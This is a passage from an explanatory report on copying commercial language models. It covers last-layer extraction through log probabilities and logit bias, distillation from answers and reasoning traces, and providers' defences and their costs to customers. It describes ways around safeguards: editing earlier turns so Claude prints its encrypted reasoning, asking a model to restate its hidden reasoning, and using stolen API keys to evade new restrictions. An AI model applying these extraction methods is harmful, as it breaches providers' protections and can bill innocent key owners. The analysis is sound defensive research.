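Hiding log probabilities therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them. The $16,384 estimate assumes eight queries per token, but a binary search to the precision they specify takes about 27, which would cost about $55,000. The best method in the table above would cost about $7,600 at the same price per query. OpenAI's API also returned slightly different answers to identical requests, probably because they ran on different machines. Accounting for these differences raised the estimate with log probabilities from $512 to $2,724.

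An attacker has to do most of this work only once. After collecting h complete outputs, the attacker can calculate any new output from about h of its entries, because every output is a weighted sum of those already collected. For the same model, with log probabilities available, this cuts the number of queries per new output from 20,000 to about 800. Anyone who has the collected outputs could publish them for others to use.

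### Why exact extraction stops there

The method works because the last layer is linear and its output is visible. Once attackers know W · G, they can calculate the hidden vector for any prompt, scrambled by G. But that vector is the sum of contributions from many earlier layers, which apply nonlinear functions to inputs attackers cannot see. The rank argument doesn't apply to nonlinear functions, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

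Earlier exact attacks started at the input instead. They exploit ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Take a network with a single unit:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4)

The output stays at zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. An attacker can find this bend and slope by changing x in small steps. The bend and slope determine what the unit does, but not its exact weights, because the weights can be rescaled without changing the output. A larger network has a bend for every unit, and researchers developed ways to find the bends and work through several layers.

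Token inputs don't allow such small steps, and many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so there are no sharp bends to find. The networks that researchers have copied exactly are also tiny. Carlini and colleagues give a three-layer network with 100 neurons as an example of what the field had been studying. These attacks also tend to recover either the entire network or nothing useful, whereas the last-layer attack recovers only part of it.

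Researchers have since looked for ways to learn more about G. One approach would exploit the fact that providers often round each weight to 4 or 8 bits to save memory. Very few choices of G would turn the extracted layer into a matrix containing only such rounded values, so in principle an attacker could search for the right one. Carlini and colleagues say this search is very hard in general, though it might be easier in particular cases.

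Another attack uses the normalisation step, which gives every hidden vector roughly the same length. The vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid (an ellipse in many dimensions). An attacker who determines the ellipsoid's exact shape can undo the stretching, leaving only a rotation unknown and halving the number of missing parameters.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated the cost of working out a model's ellipsoid from its outputs. The equation of an ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. For h = 4,096, the attacker needs about 8.4 million outputs, compared with slightly over 4,096 to find the dimension. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000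 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost over $16 million.

The attacker then has to solve the equations, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of the dimension h, so doubling h multiplies the time by 64. The researchers succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters and 64 dimensions. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used, but warn that this is only a rough guide. They tried several shortcuts without success but cannot rule out that a working one exists.

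They also propose using this difficulty to verify a model's outputs. A trusted third party who knows the model's ellipsoid could check whether a set of log probabilities came from that model, and outsiders could not practically forge such a set.

### What each defence takes from customers

Carlini and colleagues list several defences, and nearly all make the API less useful or more expensive to run:

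| Defence | Effect on the attack | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the known methods | Customers who restrict or steer the model's wording, including some who use bias as a substitute for fine-tuning |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it if the log probabilities don't reflect the ban | Customers who want to make words more or less likely without forcing the choice |
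| Refuse requests that use both bias and log probabilities | Makes it about 10 times more expensive | Customers who limit a classifier to a few labels and want to know its confidence |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the extracted layer less accurate | Evaluators and anyone else who relies on precise probabilities |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Keeps the attacker from collecting enough logits per prompt | Customers who reuse a prompt with many different biases |
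| Change the last layer | Removes the pattern that reveals h | Everyone, through a larger and slower model |

A list of banned tokens can still leak probabilities, although Carlini and colleagues say it would prevent their attack. Banning a token makes the remaining ones more likely, just as lowering its logit does. If a model has three tokens with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, banning the third raises the first to 73.1%. Dividing 66.5 by 73.1 gives 0.91, so the banned token must have had a probability of 9%. To prevent this leak, the provider has to calculate the log probabilities before applying the ban.

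Noise has to be the same each time someone sends a given prompt, or an attacker can repeat the prompt and average the noise away. Rounding the model's weights does not add enough noise to help. When Carlini and colleagues reduced a LLaMA model from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then 4, the attack worked just as well.

Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt works because an attacker needs at least h logits for each prompt, where h is the model's hidden dimension. At five logits per request, a limit of 800 requests would protect a model with more than 4,000 dimensions. But adjusting the limit to each model would reveal information about its dimension. The provider also has to count requests across all accounts, because an attacker can open many, and this requires a shared record of what customers ask, which is a privacy risk.

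The change to the last layer would add a nonlinear step that is wider than the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the final matrix alone would have over 10 billion weights. A less demanding defense is to add fake dimensions filled with faint random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, without materially affecting its predictions. This misleads an attacker about the model's width, but they do not show that it protects the weights.

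Closing the leak also removes a way for customers to check on the provider. Each model's outputs occupy their own region of the space of possible outputs, and Finlayson and colleagues showed that they could identify which training snapshot of a small open model had produced an output. If the outputs for a fixed prompt change but the region stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only some earlier layers. If the region moves, the last layer has changed too. Customers could use this method to detect an unannounced update, or to show that a company is selling somebody else's open model as its own.

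How far a provider should restrict its API depends on how useful the last layer is to a copier, and so far it seems to be of very little use. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that providers need not change their APIs at all. Some changes are still justified, because a later attack might build on the extracted layer and some of the defences are easy to add. But the risk to the weights is a weak reason to withdraw log probabilities altogether.

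Better reasons to restrict log probabilities are that they give a copier more to train on than text alone and that they reveal information about the prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use them to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the private instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the 20 highest logits to predict details of the input that the question had not asked about. It did better than chance with as few as 100 training examples. A limit of 20 tokens per position, which OpenAI's reference page gives for its API, is therefore not enough to keep the input private.

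### What OpenAI and Google changed

Until 2023, OpenAI's customers could get log probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt as well as for the reply, which would have let an attacker collect several sets of logits from one request. OpenAI removed that combination before the attack became public.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities that the API returns. Customers can still use both settings, but they can no longer use logit bias to bring an unlikely token into the list of returned log probabilities. This ended the cheap attack, which reads logits from that list. Customers lose little, though those who restrict the model to a few labels can no longer read the adjusted probabilities directly. Google changed its API too, but the researchers say only that the change made the attack harder or more expensive.

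OpenAI's change did not stop the halving search. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues described OpenAI's API as still providing everything the search needs: logit bias, a way to make the model always choose its top token, and that token's log probability. If a bias of 13 is just enough to make the model choose another token, that token's log probability is 13 lower than the top token's.

By late 2026, OpenAI had further restricted access to log probabilities on its leading models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests for log probabilities work only with the reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log probabilities.

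Support for these settings varies among older and smaller models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer tried each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest and found that it accepted logit bias and temperature but rejected requests for log probabilities. That combination blocks the cheap attack but still allows the halving search. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another developer got log probabilities for up to five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1, but got a server error when asking GPT-5.2 for more than one. A third later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its mini version. Customers who depended on the feature could not tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn it or it was broken.

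A provider that tightens its API has to check what its resellers offer. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists both logit bias and log probabilities in its API reference. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

OpenAI is retiring the models used in the original experiments, with gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and the version that Finlayson and colleagues studied on 23 October. Attacking GPT-6 Astra would be harder, even if it accepts a logit bias, which OpenAI's guide does not list among the unsupported settings. According to the guide, users cannot change the temperature, so an attacker could not make the model choose its top token every time. Each step of the search would take many repeated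 requests, and OpenAI would charge for the hidden reasoning in every one.

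## Estimating how much capability a copy gains from collected answers

A provider that has closed its parameter leaks still sells answers that a copier can train on. The copy's test score alone doesn't show how much the copier gained, because the copier starts with a model that has abilities of its own. A better measure is the share of the gap that the source model's answers closed:

share of gap closed = (copy − baseline) / (source model − baseline)

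The baseline is the score the copier could have reached without the source model. If the baseline is 40%, the source model scores 80% and the copy scores 70%, the answers closed three quarters of the gap between the baseline and the source model. Many studies leave out the baseline, and outsiders don't know what it is for any commercial laboratory.

### How a copier turns answers into a model

The copier first needs prompts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made both general and specialised copies of ChatGPT. For a general copy, they downloaded about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, along with ChatGPT answers from other public collections, so they didn't need OpenAI's API. For a specialised copy, they started with ten factual questions and their answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar pairs.

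Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says good prompts are now harder to get than good answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he estimates that a typical set has around 1 million prompts.

After collecting answers, the copier removes duplicates and, where possible, mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a script can do much of this by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code. The copier can also request several answers to each prompt and keep only the correct ones.

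Finally, the copier trains a model on what remains. At each position in a saved answer, the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the token the source model wrote more probable.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

Training software works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the copy's predictions are from the target. Let P be the source model's probabilities and Q the copy's. If the copier can see the full distribution over the vocabulary, the loss is

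L_full = Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log [P(v | x, y₍<t₎) / Q(v | x, y₍<t₎)]

where x is the prompt, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to position t, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero only when the two models agree completely. If the copier has only text, the loss is

L_text = −Σₜ log Q(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Suppose the source model gives three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the copy gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The full loss compares all three pairs of probabilities and comes to 0.07. The text loss uses only the token that the source model drew. If it drew the first token, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the copier learns nothing about how likely the other two were.

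The text loss, averaged over many answers sampled at temperature 1, equals the full loss plus a constant that depends only on the source model. The same copy therefore minimizes both losses, but a copier with only the text needs more answers to produce it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most frontier models do not expose their logits, so copiers usually cannot train on the full set of token probabilities. If an API lists the most likely tokens with their probabilities, copiers can only approximate the loss they would compute from the full set. The copy may also divide text into tokens differently from the original model, in which case the two models' probabilities don't line up.

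### Grading answers and writing tasks

A source model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the copier's model writes several attempts at a task and learns from their scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives a common formula for turning each score r into a training signal:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

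If the source model grades four attempts by the copier's model at 8, 6, 6 and 4, the training signals are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first attempt more likely and the last less likely. The copier's model writes all the text it learns from, so hiding the source model's reasoning does little to prevent the copier from using the source model as a grader.

Grading every attempt would take many requests. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek graded them with automatic checks, and Lambert argues that companies couldn't afford to have the strongest commercial models do this grading.

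A cheaper method is to collect a limited number of grades and use them to train one's own grader. DeepSeek trained the grader that judged R1's helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by its own V3 model, so a few hundred thousand judgements were enough. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) calls the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible. The small number of judgements needed for R1's grader makes that campaign harder to dismiss, though not all of the exchanges were grades.

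A model in training learns to exploit a grader's mistakes, so DeepSeek used its preference grader for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

Copiers also have source models write tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. A programming task might consist of a description, starting files and tests that check the solution. The copier's model learns by trial and error, and may end up with little of the source model's wording.

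### Early copies and the importance of the base model

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss". Whether that is true depends heavily on the model the copier starts with.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four models built on BERT, a language model that Google had published. They used either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia as queries, with simple rules for turning it into questions:

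| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (word-overlap score) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

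The last result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The copy closed only a third of the gap between that score and the original model's. With 50 times as many queries, costing about $516, it reached 72.7% and closed three quarters of the gap.

Hiding the probabilities barely helped the provider. When the researchers used only the top label, the copy's accuracy on reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and on sentence pairs from 77.8% to 77.1%. The attack worked so well largely because the provider and the copier had both started from BERT, so the copier had to reproduce only what the provider had added in a short period of training for each task.

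ChatGPT was a harder target because its underlying model was much stronger than any public model. Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. At first the copies looked excellent, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Tests of ability gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on the general conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time, and a copy trained on all the data did so 81%. The copies also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, which made raters less likely to notice their mistakes.

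Narrow copying worked much better. After training on the 6,000 specialised questions, the same model scored 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broadly matching ChatGPT would take either a far larger and more varied set of answers or a better base model, and copiers have since obtained both.

### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning trace shows how to reach an answer, including how to check a step and abandon a bad approach. DeepSeek tested how well this transfers by training open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples produced with R1. It used ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

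| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the source model | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's answers | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B trained by reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

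The last row includes a baseline that most studies lack, the scores DeepSeek got from a model of the same size without R1's answers. The answers closed 78% of the gap between that baseline and R1 in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science. The share is probably lower in science because the questions depend more on what the base model already knows. The base model still mattered in all three subjects, since the smaller models did much worse on every test.

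These figures are close to a best case for a copier, because DeepSeek owned R1 and could collect its full reasoning traces, which the leading commercial APIs withhold.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results from training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%.

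The gain on GSM8K overstates what the small model learned. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model scores about 78% on that test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to write out a solution in the expected form. The traces helped much less on MATH, a harder test, where the model scored 11.3% after training on final answers and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on the traces.

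Copiers can get more from the same source model by changing how they train. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several methods of teaching Qwen3-4B from the text of GPT-5.2's chat model. The best method, which scores the copy's own attempts against a rubric, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test from 24% to 65%. Another method, GAD, which trains the copy alongside a second model trained to distinguish the copy's answers from the source model's, reached only 28%. No method gained as much as 2 points on tests of science, health or following instructions.

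*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar but smaller advantage on long, multi-step tasks. During training, a small model could consult a stronger adviser. It scored 59.8 when the training graded its own attempts in light of that advice, and 55.4 when it imitated the adviser's responses. It scored 47.5 with consultation and ordinary reinforcement learning but no distillation.

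A provider can't judge the damage from the number of stolen answers alone, because the same answers help a company more if it has a strong base model and does its own reinforcement learning.

### What the answers cost

A rough calculation shows whether price would deter such a company. In February, Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million exchanges to MiniMax and Moonshot. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the lower figure gives

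16.4 million × 10,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens ≈ $2.5 million

and the higher one gives $6.2 million. The real bill could be much lower, because APIs charge less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model writes, and long programming sessions resend a lot of earlier text. Subscriptions and stolen cards would reduce it further.

The result would be 164 billion to 410 billion tokens. For comparison, the worked examples used to train Olmo 3 totaled 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. A set of 800,000 answers, the size DeepSeek used for its distilled models, would cost $120,000 at 10,000 tokens each. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford either, so a provider can't rely on its prices to prevent copying.

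### How far rival laboratories depend on distillation

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says Chinese developers are trying to overcome a large and growing deficit in computing power. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is quoted in Just Security as calling distillation part of the reason for Chinese laboratories' progress.

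DeepSeek's own experiment is some of the best evidence for this view. Training on R1's answers produced a better 32-billion-parameter model than more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning did, and DeepSeek describes distillation as the more economical method. The companies' reported behaviour also suggests that the answers are valuable, since Alibaba is unlikely to have sent over 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts for a trivial benefit.

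Sceptics accept that distillation helps but doubt that Chinese progress depends on it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, calls answers from frontier models a fantastic way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that losing them wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Lambert agrees, mainly because the best models now need extensive reinforcement learning. During this training, a model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and a copier can't buy them from another company.

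Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models in their training, and that a smaller source model often works better. If so, a laboratory that loses access to Claude or GPT could switch to a source model whose weights are public.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a teacher model or worked examples. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. But R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, they did not improve meaningfully.

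Even R1-Zero had some exposure to other companies' output. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of the base model's training.

Lambert builds open models and so has an interest in the dispute, as Anthropic does, but they disagree less than it seems. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a laboratory enters a field where US companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Distillation can save time there even if the laboratory would eventually have succeeded without it.

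Measuring the dependence would require training the same large model with and without the collected answers, and no laboratory has published such a comparison. Lambert's February assessment also predates Anthropic's September figures, which total more than ten times as many exchanges. The experiments so far suggest that distillation can speed up a laboratory that already knows how to train a strong model, but they don't show that Chinese progress would stall without it.

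### Whether safeguards carry over

In February, Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copied. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, makes the narrower claim that companies have released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards. It gives Zhipu as an example, accusing it of distilling the cybersecurity capabilities of leading US models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, also treats such distillation as a safety issue.

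The February claim is about what distillation does to a model, and the October claim is about what companies choose to release. The difference matters because a copy can inherit some safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a copy can learn these refusals like any other answer. Providers also run separate software to screen requests and answers, which a copy can't learn from text.

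Gudibande and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether distillation removes trained refusals. They gave their copies RealToxicityPrompts, a set of opening phrases that tend to lead language models into abusive text. The more ChatGPT conversations a copy had trained on, the less toxic its output became, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

The result may not hold for the recent campaigns. The copies in that test learned from ordinary conversations, some of which included refusals. A copier who collects only programming answers, or filters out refusals, will pass few refusals on to the copy. Avoiding abusive language is also a much easier standard to meet than refusing to help with a weapon.

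In DeepSeek's safety tests, screening software greatly reduced R1's unsafe responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 85.9% for R1 on its own to 4.3% with DeepSeek's external risk-control system. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without such a system, whether or not the model is a copy. DeepSeek advises developers who use open models to add comparable controls.

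A better test would give the same dangerous requests to a source model, a copy trained on its answers, and the copy's base model. If the copy refused less often than its base model, distillation would have made it less safe. If it refused at least as often, an unsafe release would be the fault of the company that published the copy without adding its own safeguards.

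## Protecting the model's reasoning text

A provider must give customers the model's answers but can withhold the reasoning that led to them. Copiers work hard to get that reasoning. Four of the five campaigns for which Anthropic gave totals in September sought reasoning traces, as did the operation that OpenAI shut down in July. The Frontier Model Forum counts trace extraction among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

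### How much the full trace is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether a copy learns more from the exact text of a trace than from a summary of it.

Anthropic used traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested the copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in which a model has to repair existing software. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a copy trained on full traces scored 80.4% and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The gap is about three times the standard error for a test of this size, so chance in the selection of problems probably doesn't explain it.

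The two scores don't show how much the summaries themselves taught, because 许 doesn't give the model's score before training. If that score was b, the summaries delivered this share of the gain from full traces:

(71.8 − b) / (80.4 − b)

Hiding the traces reduces the copier's gain by 17% if the starting score is 30%, and by 83% if it is 70%.

In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) describes OpenAI's comparison of copies trained on exact reasoning traces with copies trained on summaries. After this training and a small amount of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on exact traces did better on coding and defensive security work. The small amount of reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing reasoning, though a laboratory that used much more might still catch up. O’Shei reports no scores or baseline, so the size of the advantage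 can't be compared with Anthropic's 8.6 points. OpenAI uses the result to argue that protecting traces is a matter of safety, since the skills needed to defend a computer system also help in attacking one.

Both companies have a commercial reason to hide their traces. Outside researchers have published baselines with results more encouraging for copiers. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained small open models on a source model's actions at each step of a long task, without its hidden reasoning. Some runs also included short summaries of the reasoning. One test was AppWorld, where a model does everyday chores in simulated apps.

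| Source model | Copy | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions only | AppWorld | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | Actions only | AppWorld | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and the API's summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and the API's summaries | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 28% |

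With Qwen3.6-27B as the source, training on actions alone raised the smaller copy's score by 11 points, and adding the summaries raised it another 17. The trained copies acted like the source model but reasoned in their own style. Kopiczko and colleagues had no access to GPT-5.6 Luna's hidden traces, so their results don't show how much more a copier would gain from those. They do show that summaries are valuable training data, and OpenAI's API provides summaries to anyone who requests them.

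### Summaries and encryption

Providers used to show more of their models' reasoning. According to Interconnects, Google's Gemini at first showed users its reasoning traces, and some prominent early research on reasoning relied on them, but Google quickly stopped showing them, probably for fear of distillation. By Claude 4, Anthropic's API returned summaries of the reasoning, according to its *extended thinking* documentation. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the first few lines were still more detailed, which helped developers improve their prompts.

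How much a summary conceals depends on the problem. In an example from Anthropic, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists all three divisions and the result, 21, so it contains a complete solution. A summary of a long programming session has to leave out far more.

Leaving the summary out by default adds little protection, because a copier can get the summaries back by changing one setting. Anthropic gives speed as the main benefit of leaving it out.

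Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop copiers from asking the model to write a substitute. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the hidden trace, but it is still a worked solution by the source model.

The full trace leaves the provider's servers as an encrypted copy, which lets the model continue its earlier reasoning. The customer's software stores this copy and sends it back with the earlier messages, and the server decrypts it and adds it to the model's input.

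Encryption stops the customer from reading the trace, but the model has to read it and can repeat it. The people behind the July campaign against OpenAI exploited this, and other companies had the same problem. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) summarises a paper in which researchers recovered hidden reasoning as readable text. They found that encrypted traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still worked in other sessions, for other users and with other models.

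### Tying a trace to its conversation

Anthropic restricts where an encrypted reasoning trace will work. Its help article *Preserved thinking* explains that people running distillation campaigns commonly edited the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to print its reasoning. The API now checks that each trace comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that originally preceded it.

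Suppose a conversation consists of a system prompt, a first question, trace 1, a first answer, a second question and trace 2. The developer can add a third question without affecting either trace. Changing the first answer invalidates trace 2, which came after it, but not trace 1. Changing the system prompt invalidates both traces.

If the check fails, the API returns an error by default. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected traces, and the model then answers without that earlier reasoning.

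Anthropic also limits which models can read a trace. According to the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read traces from Claude Fable 5.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 and older models can't read traces from newer, stronger ones. This keeps a copier from moving a trace from a well-protected model to one with weaker safeguards. On some models, a trace works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, so a copier whose account Anthropic has banned can't keep using the same traces in an unlinked account.

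The protection varies by model and by the age of the account:

| Claude model | Accounts that can't edit earlier turns | Trace works only in its own or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. On the models in the last two rows, a copier can therefore avoid the ban on editing by stealing an API key from an established customer, whose older account is exempt. Anthropic can partly close this gap, since the API may ignore traces from an account that is no longer in good standing. The rules also cover Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so copiers can't avoid them just by buying access there.

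OpenAI has made a similar change. O'Shei reports that its API ties protected reasoning to the messages before it and, if someone edits an earlier message, automatically drops the reasoning that followed.

Binding protects traces from earlier turns, but a copier can still try to get the model to reveal its reasoning while it answers the current request, when there is no earlier trace to check.

### Refusals, classifiers and charges

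A developer can protect the reasoning text in the current request by training the model not to reveal it. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with adversarial training, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief. In adversarial training, the developer exposes a model to simulated attacks and rewards it for resisting them. The model may still fail against an attack unlike those it trained on. It must also still explain its answers, for example when a student asks how to solve an equation and needs to see the steps.

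Providers add classifiers, separate programs that look for extraction attempts in requests or for leaked reasoning in outputs. OpenAI uses both kinds. O'Shei writes that its output classifiers also check tool calls. A tool call is an instruction from the model to the customer's software, for example to run a search. A model could put its reasoning there instead of in the visible answer.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic, according to 许. It runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, and Anthropic considers it close to the standard of its safeguards against biological weapons. It has blocked several new kinds of attack, including attempts to get Claude to restate earlier reasoning in another form. 许 gives no figure for how many attacks get through, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure.

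Because attackers can retry failed requests, Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September 2026, it also resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, but only where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

Charging for blocked requests makes failed attempts expensive. If a share p of attempts succeeds, a copier needs 1/p attempts on average for each trace, and the charge means paying for all of them instead of only the successful one. A set of 800,000 traces that costs $120,000 when every attempt succeeds would cost $60 million at one success in 500, assuming that a blocked request costs as much as a full answer. The real cost would be lower if the safeguard stops the model early. Someone using a stolen key pays nothing, and the key's owner is billed for the failed attempts too.

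Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the number as "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The web summary of Anthropic's post claims more broadly that the company has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90 percent. The token count doesn't support this broader claim, because a copier can train on ordinary answers, summaries or grades without taking any hidden reasoning.

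The figure's main strength is that it comes from real traffic, so it reflects what copiers did when they met the new defences. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose it saw copiers take 100 units of reasoning before the change and 5 afterwards, a fall of 95%. If they also took 10 units unseen in each period, the true fall was from 110 to 15, or 86%. If some copiers switched to a method Anthropic can't see, and the unseen amount rose from 10 to 30, the true fall was from 110 to 35, or 68%.

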